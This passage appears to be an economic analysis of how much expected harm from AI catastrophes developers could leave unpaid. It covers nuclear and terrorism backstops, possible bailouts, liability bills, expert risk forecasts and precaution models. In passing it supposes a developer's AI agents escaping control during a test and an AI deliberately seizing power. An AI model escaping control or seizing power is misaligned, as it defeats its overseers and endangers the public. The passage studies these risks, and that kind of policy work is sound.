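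*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) concludes that governments cannot credibly promise to withhold relief from disaster victims or to let a critical industry fail. But they don't always help. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and the next day the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer American International Group. The government took almost 80% of the insurer in return, so the insurer's shareholders lost most of what they had even though the company survived.

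Governments could reduce charity hazard by charging for the protection in advance, at a price that reflects each firm's risk, as Trout proposes for AI. They have seldom managed to do this. For example, Trout describes how the original fee for federal protection of nuclear plants was a fixed multiple of a plant's power output, so an operator couldn't lower it by running the plant more safely. He adds that the government itself would be judgment-proof for the very worst catastrophes.

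### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

American nuclear law combines compulsory insurance, a levy on the whole industry and a liability cap. The operator of each large nuclear plant must carry $500m of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158m for each reactor it owns, or about $166m with a surcharge that applies if the money runs out. With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $16bn, which is the most that operators owe the public.

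No operator has to pay more than about $25m of the levy per reactor in a year, so the whole industry would contribute about $2.3bn a year. Victims of the largest accidents could wait more than six years for the full amount.

Under the original 1957 act, insurers covered the first $60m and the federal government promised the next $500m. Congress began phasing out that promise for commercial plants in 1975 and replaced it with the levy. Trout attributes the change to concern about charity hazard. CSIS describes the federal government as still backing both private layers. That overstates its commitment, because Congress has promised only to review the accident and take whatever action it thinks necessary if the $16bn runs out.

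The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 cost insurers about $71m, well within the private layer. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has exceeded ¥10tn, or very roughly $70bn. An American accident on that scale would use up both layers, and Congress or the victims would have to cover more than three-quarters of the damage.

For a nuclear operator, an analyst can count the levy as insurance, because the operators in effect insure one another. The levy does much less to close the incentive gap, because the operator at fault contributes the same amount per reactor as every other operator, although it also loses its own plant. Trout notes that, despite the levy, operators didn't set up an effective body to police one another until after Three Mile Island. The cap also shifts risk to the public without charging operators for it, and economists have tried to estimate this implicit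 subsidy.

### Terrorism insurance

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 to bring insurers back into the market after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Under the act, the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism. The most recent extension, passed in 2019, runs to the end of 2027.

The Treasury first has to certify an attack as an act of terrorism, and insured losses across the industry must exceed $200m. Each insurer then pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. Suppose an insurer with $5bn in premiums faces $6bn in claims. It pays the first $1bn and a fifth of the remaining $5bn, for a total of $2bn, and the government pays $4bn. The program covers total losses up to $100bn a year, and neither the government nor an insurer that has met its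 deductible has to pay for losses above that.

The government charges nothing in advance. The Treasury may later recover money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies generally, so what a company pays doesn't depend on how careful it was. Trout cites evidence that the program has made insurers less careful than similar programs in other rich countries have. But he credits this program and the nuclear one with getting companies to buy more private insurance, which leaves less for an improvised rescue to cover.

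This money could reach victims of an AI catastrophe only in limited circumstances. CSIS points out that the act applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. An attack by terrorists using an AI model might qualify, but an accident in which a model escaped its developer's control almost certainly would not. The government also shares only insured losses, so if a policy excluded generative AI, victims would probably lose the federal money as well as the insurer's.

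Even when the program applies, it works like private reinsurance and doesn't raise policy limits, so an analyst who has already counted the policies should add nothing for it.

### The airlines after 11 September

Congress can also act without a program already in place. Eleven days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, which gave the airlines financial aid, capped their liability and provided compensation for victims.

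The airlines got $5bn in cash and access to up to $10bn in loan guarantees, of which they used about $1.6bn. The law limited their liability for the attacks to the insurance they already had, about $1.5bn for each hijacked plane. Victims could still collect the insurance (*I* in the estimate) but nothing from the airlines' own resources.

The law also created the victims' compensation fund. In its first round, which ended in 2004, the fund paid about $7bn to the families of 2,880 people who had died and to 2,680 injured people. Applicants had to give up the right to sue the airlines, and about 97% of eligible families did so. The fund has awarded more than $14bn since Congress reopened it, mainly for people who became ill after exposure to the dust.

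Airlines could hardly have counted on this help before the attacks, so it can't have made them much less careful. But it does give the owners of other important companies a reason to hope for similar help.

Victims have less reason to count on a fund like the one for September 11. Congress created no comparable fund for the 168 people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. After COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, the federal government offered bereaved families up to $9,000 towards each funeral. Cost is one likely reason it didn't offer more. At the September 11 fund's average of about $3.5m per death in today's money, compensating a million families would cost $3.5tn, or about half of what the federal government spends in a year. A similar fund is therefore more plausible after an AI disaster that kills 3,000 people than after one that kills a million.

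### What officials have said about rescuing AI developers

The best-known dispute over a federal backstop for AI concerned borrowing, not accidents. On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", Tangermann reported in *Trump Admin Says It's Not Bailing Out the AI Industry*. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly", Common Dreams reported. She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments.

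David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models and that others would replace any that failed (Dataconomy, 2025). Sam Altman then said that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Unnamed officials told Bloomberg Government that the idea was not under consideration (*Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

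In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" and could not take responsibility on their behalf (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He was responding to warnings from within the industry that AI might cause human extinction.

The administration's treatment of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is some evidence to the contrary. Nvidia lost about $1.5tn in market value in November 2026 amid a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned. Trump pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did. Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) quotes former labor secretary Robert Reich, who took this to mean the government now considered Nvidia too big to fail. But pressing a board to rehire someone is much cheaper than paying a company's debts, and Nvidia had not caused a disaster.

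Congress may be less willing to help. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026) called on his fellow lawmakers to rule out a taxpayer rescue in advance. Leading House Democrats had drafted a resolution against AI bailouts in October, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). But both Schiff and the resolution addressed a collapse in AI investment, and a member of Congress who would let a developer's lenders lose their money might still vote to compensate the families of people killed by its model.

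### How likely is a rescue?

Trout sets two conditions for charity hazard among AI developers. The catastrophe has to be large enough to trigger an emergency government response, and the government has to see the industry as critical enough to the economy or national security to support it afterwards. He considers the first met until someone can rule out more of the disasters that experts warn about. He thinks the second is becoming more likely, since both political parties increasingly treat AI as vital.

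But an industry can be critical even if some companies in it aren't. Sacks's argument that a competitor would replace a failed developer is a good reason to doubt that the government would rescue a developer if it were the only one in trouble. The government has also been willing to do without one developer's products. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Sacks's argument is weaker if one disaster frightens customers and lenders away from all the developers. Anthropic's $900.9bn of computing commitments could also give its suppliers a reason to lobby for a rescue.

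Trout adds that a public backlash would make a rescue less likely, because a government under pressure to restrict AI will find it hard to give the companies money. But he treats restriction and rescue as only partly exclusive, and Japan did both after the Fukushima disaster. It shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, but in 2012 it also put ¥1tn into the plant's owner, Tepco, which had to keep supplying electricity and paying victims. The government took control of Tepco, whose shares had by then lost about 90% of their value.

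The cause of the disaster would also matter. If terrorists misused a model despite serious precautions, its developer could present itself as a victim, as the airlines did. If the developer's own agents escaped during a test, it would look more like BP, whose shareholders paid for the oil spill.

An emergency response is nearly certain after any large American disaster, and some payment to victims is likely, though it may be small. A government might well keep a failed developer's models running for customers who depended on them, but it could do so by taking over the company or selling it, leaving the old owners little. A rescue that preserves a large part of the owners' stake therefore seems the least likely of these, though nobody has a record of similar cases to estimate its probability from.

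### Bills that would reduce what developers owe

The government could also relieve developers in advance by limiting what victims can claim. By October 2026, Congress had passed no federal AI law. CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* described a proposal under discussion that September, which would give developers a duty to design against catastrophic risks and block some state AI laws. Anthropic's draft bill would also override some state laws. The accounts of these two proposals don't mention a liability cap. One House Democrat's October draft would instead make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

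Other bills would protect developers that publish certain information. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if they published specified information about their models. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers that had published safety reports from liability for mass deaths or billion-dollar damage, unless they had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

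Under Ohio's House Bill 628, CSIS explains, if a licensed outside organisation had verified an AI system, courts would presume that the developer wasn't liable for the kinds of harm the verification covered. Victims could overcome this presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer engaged in intentional misconduct, misled the organisation or hid risks discovered later. The bill was still in committee in August 2026. Connecticut has enacted a milder version, a pilot beginning in July 2027 in which verification will count as evidence in court.

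None of these measures sets a dollar limit, but the stronger ones could reduce what victims collect by more than a cap would. If the Ohio presumption applied, D could be close to zero even for a developer with $249bn in cash. The developer would then have less reason to prevent the harm beyond what it had to do to pass the inspection.

In November 2026 Trump's AI task force urged federal agencies to give companies at least 12 months of flexibility if they voluntarily reported cybersecurity problems in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The recommendation concerns penalties from regulators, so it wouldn't by itself stop victims from suing, and it shouldn't lower D, although Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call it protection from damages for AI developers.

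### A staged federal backstop

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI modeled on the nuclear system. It cites a sketch from an industry report by staff of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, several insurers and others. In that sketch, about $500m of private insurance would pay first, followed by an industry-funded pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Federal money would cover losses beyond both. CSIS prefers this to the terrorism program because developers and insurers would lose their own money first.

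CSIS uses "staged" to mean that Congress should wait for better information before committing money. It wants a national database of AI incidents and a survey of which losses insurers really won't cover. The law should also define in advance which model failures qualify, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Otherwise, the parties could argue in court for years over whether the backstop applied.

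The estimate depends heavily on whether Congress would also copy the nuclear liability cap. If there were a $20bn pool and no cap, the private layers would add as much as $20.5bn to what victims could collect. If liability were capped at $20.5bn, victims of a $1tn disaster would lose their claim to the rest of Anthropic's cash, and the government would have to pay them about $229bn to leave them no worse off than they are today.

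### Entering an uncertain rescue

Since the proposed backstop doesn't exist, an estimate for today should leave it out. An improvised rescue is harder to leave out, because owners may already expect one. If *q* is the probability they give to a rescue and *k* is the share of their stake they expect to keep if it happens, the stake they have at risk is

$$S_{\text{risk}} = S\,(1 - qk)$$

If owners expect a 40% chance of keeping half their stake, *qk* is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the stake at risk falls by 20%. For the developer worth $10bn, it falls to $8bn, and the incentive gap in a $100bn disaster rises from $90bn to $92bn. Testing that cuts the chance of that disaster from 1% to 0.5% is then worth $40m to the owners instead of $50m.

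The same expectation can make a bigger difference to a rich developer. At the 25 November share price, Anthropic's owners had about $985bn at stake, so a $1tn catastrophe left an incentive gap of $15bn. Reducing the stake by 20% raises the gap to $212bn. At the December price of $1.63tn, the reduced stake would still be about $1.3tn, so there would be no gap.

*q* should reflect what the owners believe before the disaster, even if they are wrong, so a firm statement from the Treasury could improve their incentives without changing what a future government would do. *q* should also vary with the size of the loss, because nobody would expect a rescue after a $5bn accident that the developer could pay for itself. The 40% is an illustration and probably too high, given how shareholders fared at American International Group and Tepco. A more cautious guess would be a 20% chance of keeping a quarter,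 which lowers the stake by 5%. It makes sense to run the estimate with reductions of zero, 5% and 20%.

For payments to victims, the analyst has to use a different probability, which is their own estimate of what Congress would do. Suppose a disaster kills 10,000 people, and there is a 70% chance that Congress pays each family $3.5m. The expected payment is $24.5bn, but the families would receive either $35bn in total or nothing, so the estimate should show both outcomes as well as the average.

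## Calculating how much expected harm goes unpaid

After estimating the possible losses and how much developers could pay, an analyst still needs a probability for each loss. Experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by a factor of more than 100, but much of that disagreement doesn't affect the share of expected harm that goes unpaid. A smaller disagreement, about how much rarer a $10tn disaster is than a $100bn one, can more than double that share.

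### A worked example

With *E* standing for an average weighted by probability, the formula for the unpaid share becomes

$$\text{unpaid share} = \frac{E[\max(L - A,\ 0)]}{E[L]}$$

Suppose a developer could pay at most $150bn and might cause any of four disasters, but no more than one in a given year. Suppose also that a court would award damages for the whole loss.

| Loss | Chance per year | Expected harm per year | Unpaid part |
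|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | 1% | $0.1bn | None |
| $100bn | 0.3% | $0.3bn | None |
| $1tn | 0.1% | $1.0bn | $0.85bn |
| $10tn | 0.02% | $2.0bn | $1.97bn |
| Total | 1.42% | $3.4bn | $2.82bn |

The unpaid share of expected harm is 2.82/3.4, or 83%, even though this developer could pay in full for more than nine out of ten of the disasters it might cause. The disasters it could not fully pay for account for most of the expected harm.

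The share of expected harm that goes unpaid changes with the amount a developer can pay. The $20bn figure is Trout's upper limit for one company's insurance, $249bn is Anthropic's cash after its November share sales, and $1.5tn is close to Anthropic's market value in December.

| Payable amount | Unpaid share | Without the $10tn disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn | 95% | 87% |
| $150bn | 83% | 61% |
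| $249bn | 79% | 54% |
| $1.5tn | 50% | Zero |

The last row understates the unpaid share, because a developer that could raise $1.5tn after a $10bn accident might have only its cash left after a $10tn one. If A is $1.5tn for the two smaller disasters and $249bn for the two larger ones, the unpaid share is 79%, the same as if A were $249bn for all four. An analyst with limited time should therefore focus on what the developer could pay after the worst disasters.

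Multiplying every probability in the example by ten raises expected harm to $34bn a year and the unpaid sum to $28bn, but the unpaid share is still 83%, because both sums grow tenfold. Two people who disagree only about how dangerous AI is overall will therefore agree about the unpaid share but not about the unpaid sum, which matters when deciding how much to spend on preventing the harm.

The result is different if only the chance of the largest disaster changes. Raising the chance of the $10tn loss from 0.02% to 0.2% a year raises the unpaid share from 83% to 96%. Lowering the chance to 0.002% reduces the share to 65%.

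This makes it easier to use published forecasts, most of which cover the whole AI industry. Attributing a fifth of every risk to one developer doesn't change that developer's unpaid share. But if the developer is responsible for a larger fraction of the small accidents than of the large ones, perhaps because it sells many products that can do little to help make weapons, its unpaid share will be lower than the industry's.

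### When a loss can be any size

Real losses don't come in four sizes. Insurers and economists often describe the sizes of rare, damaging events with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds some amount *x* is

$$P(L > x) = \left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^a$$

Here *m* is the smallest loss that counts as a catastrophe, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly larger losses become rarer. If *a* is above 1, the average loss is *am*/(*a* − 1). For any A of at least *m*, the average excess over A is $m^a A^{1-a}/(a-1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives

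$$\text{unpaid share} = \frac{1}{a}\left(\frac{m}{A}\right)^{a-1}$$

The yearly chance of a catastrophe doesn't appear in this formula, because it cancels out here too. With *m* at $1bn, the shares are:

| Exponent | A loss ten times as large is rarer by a factor of | A = $20bn | A = $150bn | A = $1.5tn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32 | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 16 | 46% | 31% | 19% |
| 1.05 | 11 | 82% | 74% | 66% |

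For the developer with $150bn, changing the exponent from 1.2 to 1.05 raises the unpaid share from 31% to 74%, a larger effect than reducing the payable amount to $20bn. Yet the two exponents represent similar assumptions: a disaster ten times larger is 16 times rarer with an exponent of 1.2 and 11 times rarer with 1.05. Telling them apart would take a long record of disasters, which AI does not have.

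The formula also assumes that losses have no upper limit, which matters a great deal when *a* is close to 1. The world's households own roughly $500tn. If the analyst counts any larger loss as $500tn, the unpaid share for the developer with $150bn falls from 74% to 49% when *a* is 1.05, but only from 31% to 26% when *a* is 1.2. In the first case, about half of the expected harm came from the part of losses above $500tn. Whether to count that part depends on whether the loss is meant to measure property or human lives, since the statistical value of enough lives can exceed the world's wealth.

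### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group invited researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in six leading conferences and journals. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

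The best-known question concerns the chance that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (2023 survey wording, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. A change of method probably doesn't explain the increase. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the surveys as very similar, and the group had already made its biggest change to whom it invited in 2023, when it expanded from two publication venues to six.

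Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the chance at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. If the analyst trusts every researcher equally, the mean is better than the median for calculating expected harm, because expected harm is proportional to probability. But a few answers close to 100% can raise the mean considerably.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on these numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey. He argued that the way it framed its questions promoted the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The sample probably also includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

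Wording clearly affects the survey's answers about automation. Researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave an even chance that it would be possible by 2098. The two questions are so similar that a 56-year difference is hard to explain as considered opinion, and the question about extinction may be just as sensitive to wording.

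The answers are also nearly two years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. That suggests growing concern, but an opinion about policy can't be used as a probability in the formula.

Forecasting panels ask narrower questions, usually with deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events). The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100bn of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

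The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave a 1% chance of this happening by 2050 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 5% chance if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

People can discuss AI risk at length and still disagree about it. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the same institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

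Some people in the industry are even more worried. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems act in line with human values, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

### Converting long-run forecasts to yearly ones

A developer's finances change from year to year, so the estimate needs a yearly probability. If *P* is the chance of a catastrophe within *T* years, the yearly chance is

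$$p = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/T}$$

A 10% chance over 30 years is therefore about 0.35% a year. Dividing 10% by 30 gives nearly the same answer, but division gets less accurate as *P* increases.

| Forecast | Probability | Yearly equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| AI event with 50 deaths or $100bn of damage by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, experts) | 62% | 3.9% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2050, slow progress (same panel) | 1% | 0.04% |
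| AI kills over 10% of humanity by 2050, rapid progress (same panel) | 5% | 0.21% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, concerned group) | 20% | 0.29% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (same study, skeptical group) | 0.12% | 0.0016% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline (Portfolio, median researcher) | 10% | 0.35% if spread over 30 years |
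| Extinction within a decade (Hubinger, in the L.A. Times) | Over 10% | Over 1% |

The AI Impacts survey question has no deadline, so the analyst has to choose one. Spreading the 10% over 75 years instead of 30 reduces the yearly probability from 0.35% to 0.14%.

The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year and that getting through one year safely doesn't change the risk in the next. The panel's answers suggest that the risk changes over time. If progress is rapid, the median forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply a yearly risk of about 0.2% until 2050 and half that afterwards. If progress is slow, they imply that the risk more than doubles after 2030 and later falls back. These figures are rough because the median answer for each date may come from a different expert. The timing matters because Anthropic may have spent most of its $249bn by the time the risk is highest.

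Some studies avoid the conversion by asking for a yearly figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 leading forecasters for the risk, in 2028 alone, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants also estimated how that risk would change if language models became more capable or developers added safeguards. This format is well suited to estimating unpaid harm because it specifies a year, a cause and a minimum number of deaths. An analyst can convert that number into a minimum loss of $1.41tn using the central US value per life.

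### One threshold can cover very different losses

Even a precise probability is of little use if it covers losses of very different sizes. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers (the Delphi method). An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100bn, or did intangible harm on a similar scale, such as a collapse of democracy.

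On average, the experts gave a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would have a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. They gave a 12% chance if practical, cost-effective precautions were taken. These chances work out to about 4.6% and 2.5% a year.

A million American deaths would represent a loss of $14.1tn, 141 times the $100bn threshold. A developer with $249bn could pay for all of a $100bn disaster but less than 2% of the loss from a million deaths. The experts' 21% figure is therefore consistent with an unpaid share of zero or of 98%, depending on which disasters they had in mind. If 99 out of 100 of these catastrophes cost $100bn each and the other one killed a million people, the unpaid share would be 58%.

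The category below catastrophic has the same problem. It includes financial losses between $100m and $10bn, but also disasters with up to a million deaths, so a cyberattack that cost $200m would be in the same category as an epidemic that killed 900,000 people. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different kinds of harm might not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever was easiest to quantify.

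Adding the probabilities for different risks would be another mistake, because one disaster could belong to several categories. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, but they didn't estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen. Some of the risks, such as greater inequality and a concentration of power, also wouldn't give anyone an obvious claim for damages.

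Studies differ partly because they define catastrophe differently. For comparison, Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but those forecasters were considering around 800 million deaths, not one million. The two sets of answers may be consistent, since nobody asked either group about the losses in between.

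### Why extinction needs its own line

If AI killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate and no court to order payment, so the whole loss would go unpaid. The same would be true of the permanent disempowerment that AI Impacts asked about, if it left human courts with no power over AI systems or whoever controlled them.

Putting a value on that loss is harder. At the central US estimate of the value of a life, the deaths of 8.3 billion people would come to about $117,000tn. A value per life has little meaning on this scale, and the total leaves out everyone who would otherwise have lived later. But it is enough to show how counting these deaths changes the estimate.

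The skeptical group's figure of 0.0016% a year is the lowest in the table. If we treat their existential catastrophe as extinction, the expected harm is about $1.8tn a year, over 500 times the $3.4bn from the four disasters in the worked example. Adding it raises Anthropic's unpaid share from 79% to more than 99.9%. The concerned group's figure is about 170 times higher and also gives more than 99.9%, so the groups' disagreement about the danger hardly affects the result.

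Including extinction makes the unpaid share almost useless for comparing developers, because a start-up with $200m and Alphabet would both leave nearly all expected harm unpaid. No realistic amount of insurance would change that. But leaving extinction out ignores what many people consider the most important reason to worry about AI. An analyst should report the share with and without extinction, and give the probability of extinction separately.

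### Results from real forecasts

The panel's two sets of forecasts can replace the invented probabilities. One covers events with at least 50 deaths or $100bn of damage, and the other covers catastrophes that kill over 10% of humanity. Suppose each of the smaller events costs $100bn, which is probably too high for most of them, and each of the larger ones costs $500tn. The $500tn is roughly $600,000 for each of about 830 million lives, far below any American figure for the value of a life.

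| What the estimate includes | A = $20bn | A = $249bn | A = $1.5tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the smaller events | 80% | Zero | Zero |
| Both kinds, slow AI progress | Over 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Both kinds, rapid AI progress | Over 99% | Over 99% | 99% |

For a developer with $249bn, the unpaid share of expected harm could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%. The range is this wide because the forecasts include no separate estimate for disasters costing between $1tn and $20tn, such as a global cyberattack or a pandemic like COVID-19. These losses affect the share most once the analyst excludes the very worst catastrophes.

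One way to estimate the chances of losses between the two forecasts is to draw a Pareto curve through both. The curve runs from a 3.9% yearly chance of losing at least $0.7bn (the statistical value of 50 lives) to a 0.04% chance of losing at least $500tn. Its exponent is 0.34, so the chance of losing at least a given amount falls by only about half when that amount is ten times as large. The chance of a loss above $1tn would then be around 0.33% a year, or about once in 300 years.

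The earlier formula doesn't work when the exponent is below 1, because the average loss would be infinite without an upper limit. The analyst can instead drop every loss above $20tn from the curve and calculate the unpaid share of expected harm from the rest. That share is 97% for a developer that can pay $20bn, 86% for one with $249bn and 62% for one with $1.5tn. Using the panel's forecast for rapid AI progress raises the 86% figure to 90%.

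These percentages are less reliable than they look, because a curve through two points assumes that losses become rarer at a steady rate over the whole range, and the experts may not believe that. Someone who worries mainly about an AI system deliberately seizing power might think it would kill either hardly anyone or billions of people, in which case the curve overstates the chance of a $5tn disaster. But some members of the panel expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before one could kill a tenth of humanity, so they would put more probability on the middle of the range than the curve does.

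A better survey would ask directly about several sizes of loss. Trout has proposed that a government agency regularly ask experts, including developers, how likely models trained with a given amount of computing power are to cause specified disasters. To encourage honest answers, the agency would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert also predicts what the others will answer, and the agency pays more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts do best by telling the truth as long as they expect most others to do so. Developers would still have a reason to understate the risk if their answers affected their own fees, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when setting its fee.

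### What nuclear power shows about the method

Economists have similarly calculated the implicit subsidy that nuclear operators get from the Price-Anderson Act's limit on their liability. The subsidy is the numerator of the unpaid-share formula, with the liability limit in place of A.

Estimates of the subsidy differ by a factor of about 37. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22m a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3m. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000. For 100 reactors, that is $2.2bn, $230m or $60m a year. The estimates use dollars of different years and the liability limit rose over time, but neither comes close to explaining the difference.

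Expected harm is hard to calculate mainly because too few large accidents have happened to measure how likely they are. The premiums that private insurers charge to cover smaller accidents give a rough idea of how likely those are, and an economist can extrapolate from them to larger ones. The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve relating an accident's size to its probability.

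Suppose an insurer covers the first $500m of damage from each accident and expects to pay an average of $500,000 a year for each reactor. Suppose also that accident costs follow a Pareto distribution starting at $10m, and that operators' liability stops at $16bn. The expected harm above the limit is then:

- about $9,000 a year for each reactor if the exponent is 1.5;
- about $154,000 if it is 1.2;
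- about $1.5m if it is 1.05.

The insurer's expected payments are the same in all three cases, but the largest subsidy is about 165 times the smallest. With AI, analysts don't have a reliable premium for small accidents to start from. The worst case is also harder to estimate for AI than for a nuclear reactor, because engineers can estimate how much radioactive material a reactor contains and where the wind might carry it.

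The expected harm above a legal limit can also be greater than the limit's value to an operator, because without the limit the operator would still pay only until its money ran out. Suppose there is a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $70bn accident at a reactor whose owner could pay $20bn beyond the insurance and the industry levy. The harm above the $16bn limit is $54bn, or $540,000 a year on average. But abolishing the limit would cost the owner at most $20bn after such an accident, or $200,000 a year on average. The other $340,000 a year would go unpaid with or without the Price-Anderson Act.

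## Working out how the shortfall changes spending on safety

How much less a developer spends on safety depends on the size of the shortfall and how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Shavell combined the two in a simple model that economists still use as their starting point.

### The model

Let *x* be what a developer spends on precaution in a year, and *p*(*x*) the chance that it causes a disaster that year. More spending makes a disaster less likely, but each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If the disaster would cost L, the best level of spending for society as a whole is the one that minimises

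$$x + p(x)\,L$$

which is the cost of the precaution plus the expected harm that remains. The owners can't lose more than their stake, S, so they minimise

$$x + p(x)\,\min(L,\ S)$$

For both society and the owners, it is worth spending on precaution until the last dollar reduces their own expected loss by one dollar. The owners stop earlier when the most they can lose, S, is smaller than the full damage, L, because each dollar of precaution then saves them less than it saves society. If S is at least as large as L, the owners count the full damage and spend the right amount. For a developer such as Anthropic, S is closer to the company's market value than to its cash.

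Suppose that a developer has a 1% chance a year of causing a $1tn disaster if it spends nothing, and that

$$p(x) = 1\% \times e^{-x/\$1\text{bn}}$$

With this curve, every additional $693m of safety spending halves the risk. The first $1m reduces expected harm by about $10m. Each further $1m reduces it by less, and at $2.30bn the reduction only equals the $1m spent, so $2.30bn is the best level of spending. The chance of disaster is then 0.10%.

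For owners with $150bn at stake, the first $1m spent on safety reduces their expected loss by only $1.5m, and they stop spending at $0.41bn, which leaves the chance of disaster at 0.67%. They spend $1.9bn less than they would if they counted the whole $1tn loss, and expected harm is $6.7bn a year instead of $1bn. Owners with less than $100bn at stake spend nothing, because even the first dollar would reduce their expected loss by less than a dollar. Owners with $1.5tn at stake count the whole loss, so they spend the full $2.30bn.

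### Why spending doesn't fall by the unpaid share

If the disaster would cost $10tn instead of $1tn, the best level of spending on safety rises to $4.61bn, and owners with $1.5tn at stake no longer spend enough, because they stop at $2.71bn.

| Loss | Owners' stake | Share of the loss above the stake | Best spending | Owners' spending | Fall in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1tn | $150bn | 85% | $2.30bn | $0.41bn | 82% |
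| $1tn | $1.5tn | None | $2.30bn | $2.30bn | None |
| $10tn | $1.5tn | 85% | $4.61bn | $2.71bn | 41% |

In the first and last rows the owners stand to lose the same fraction of the harm, yet spending falls by 82% in one case and 41% in the other. The shortfall in dollars is $1.90bn both times. With this curve, that shortfall depends only on the ratio of the loss to the stake:

$$x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{owners}} = \$1\text{bn} \times \ln\!\left(\frac{L}{S}\right)$$

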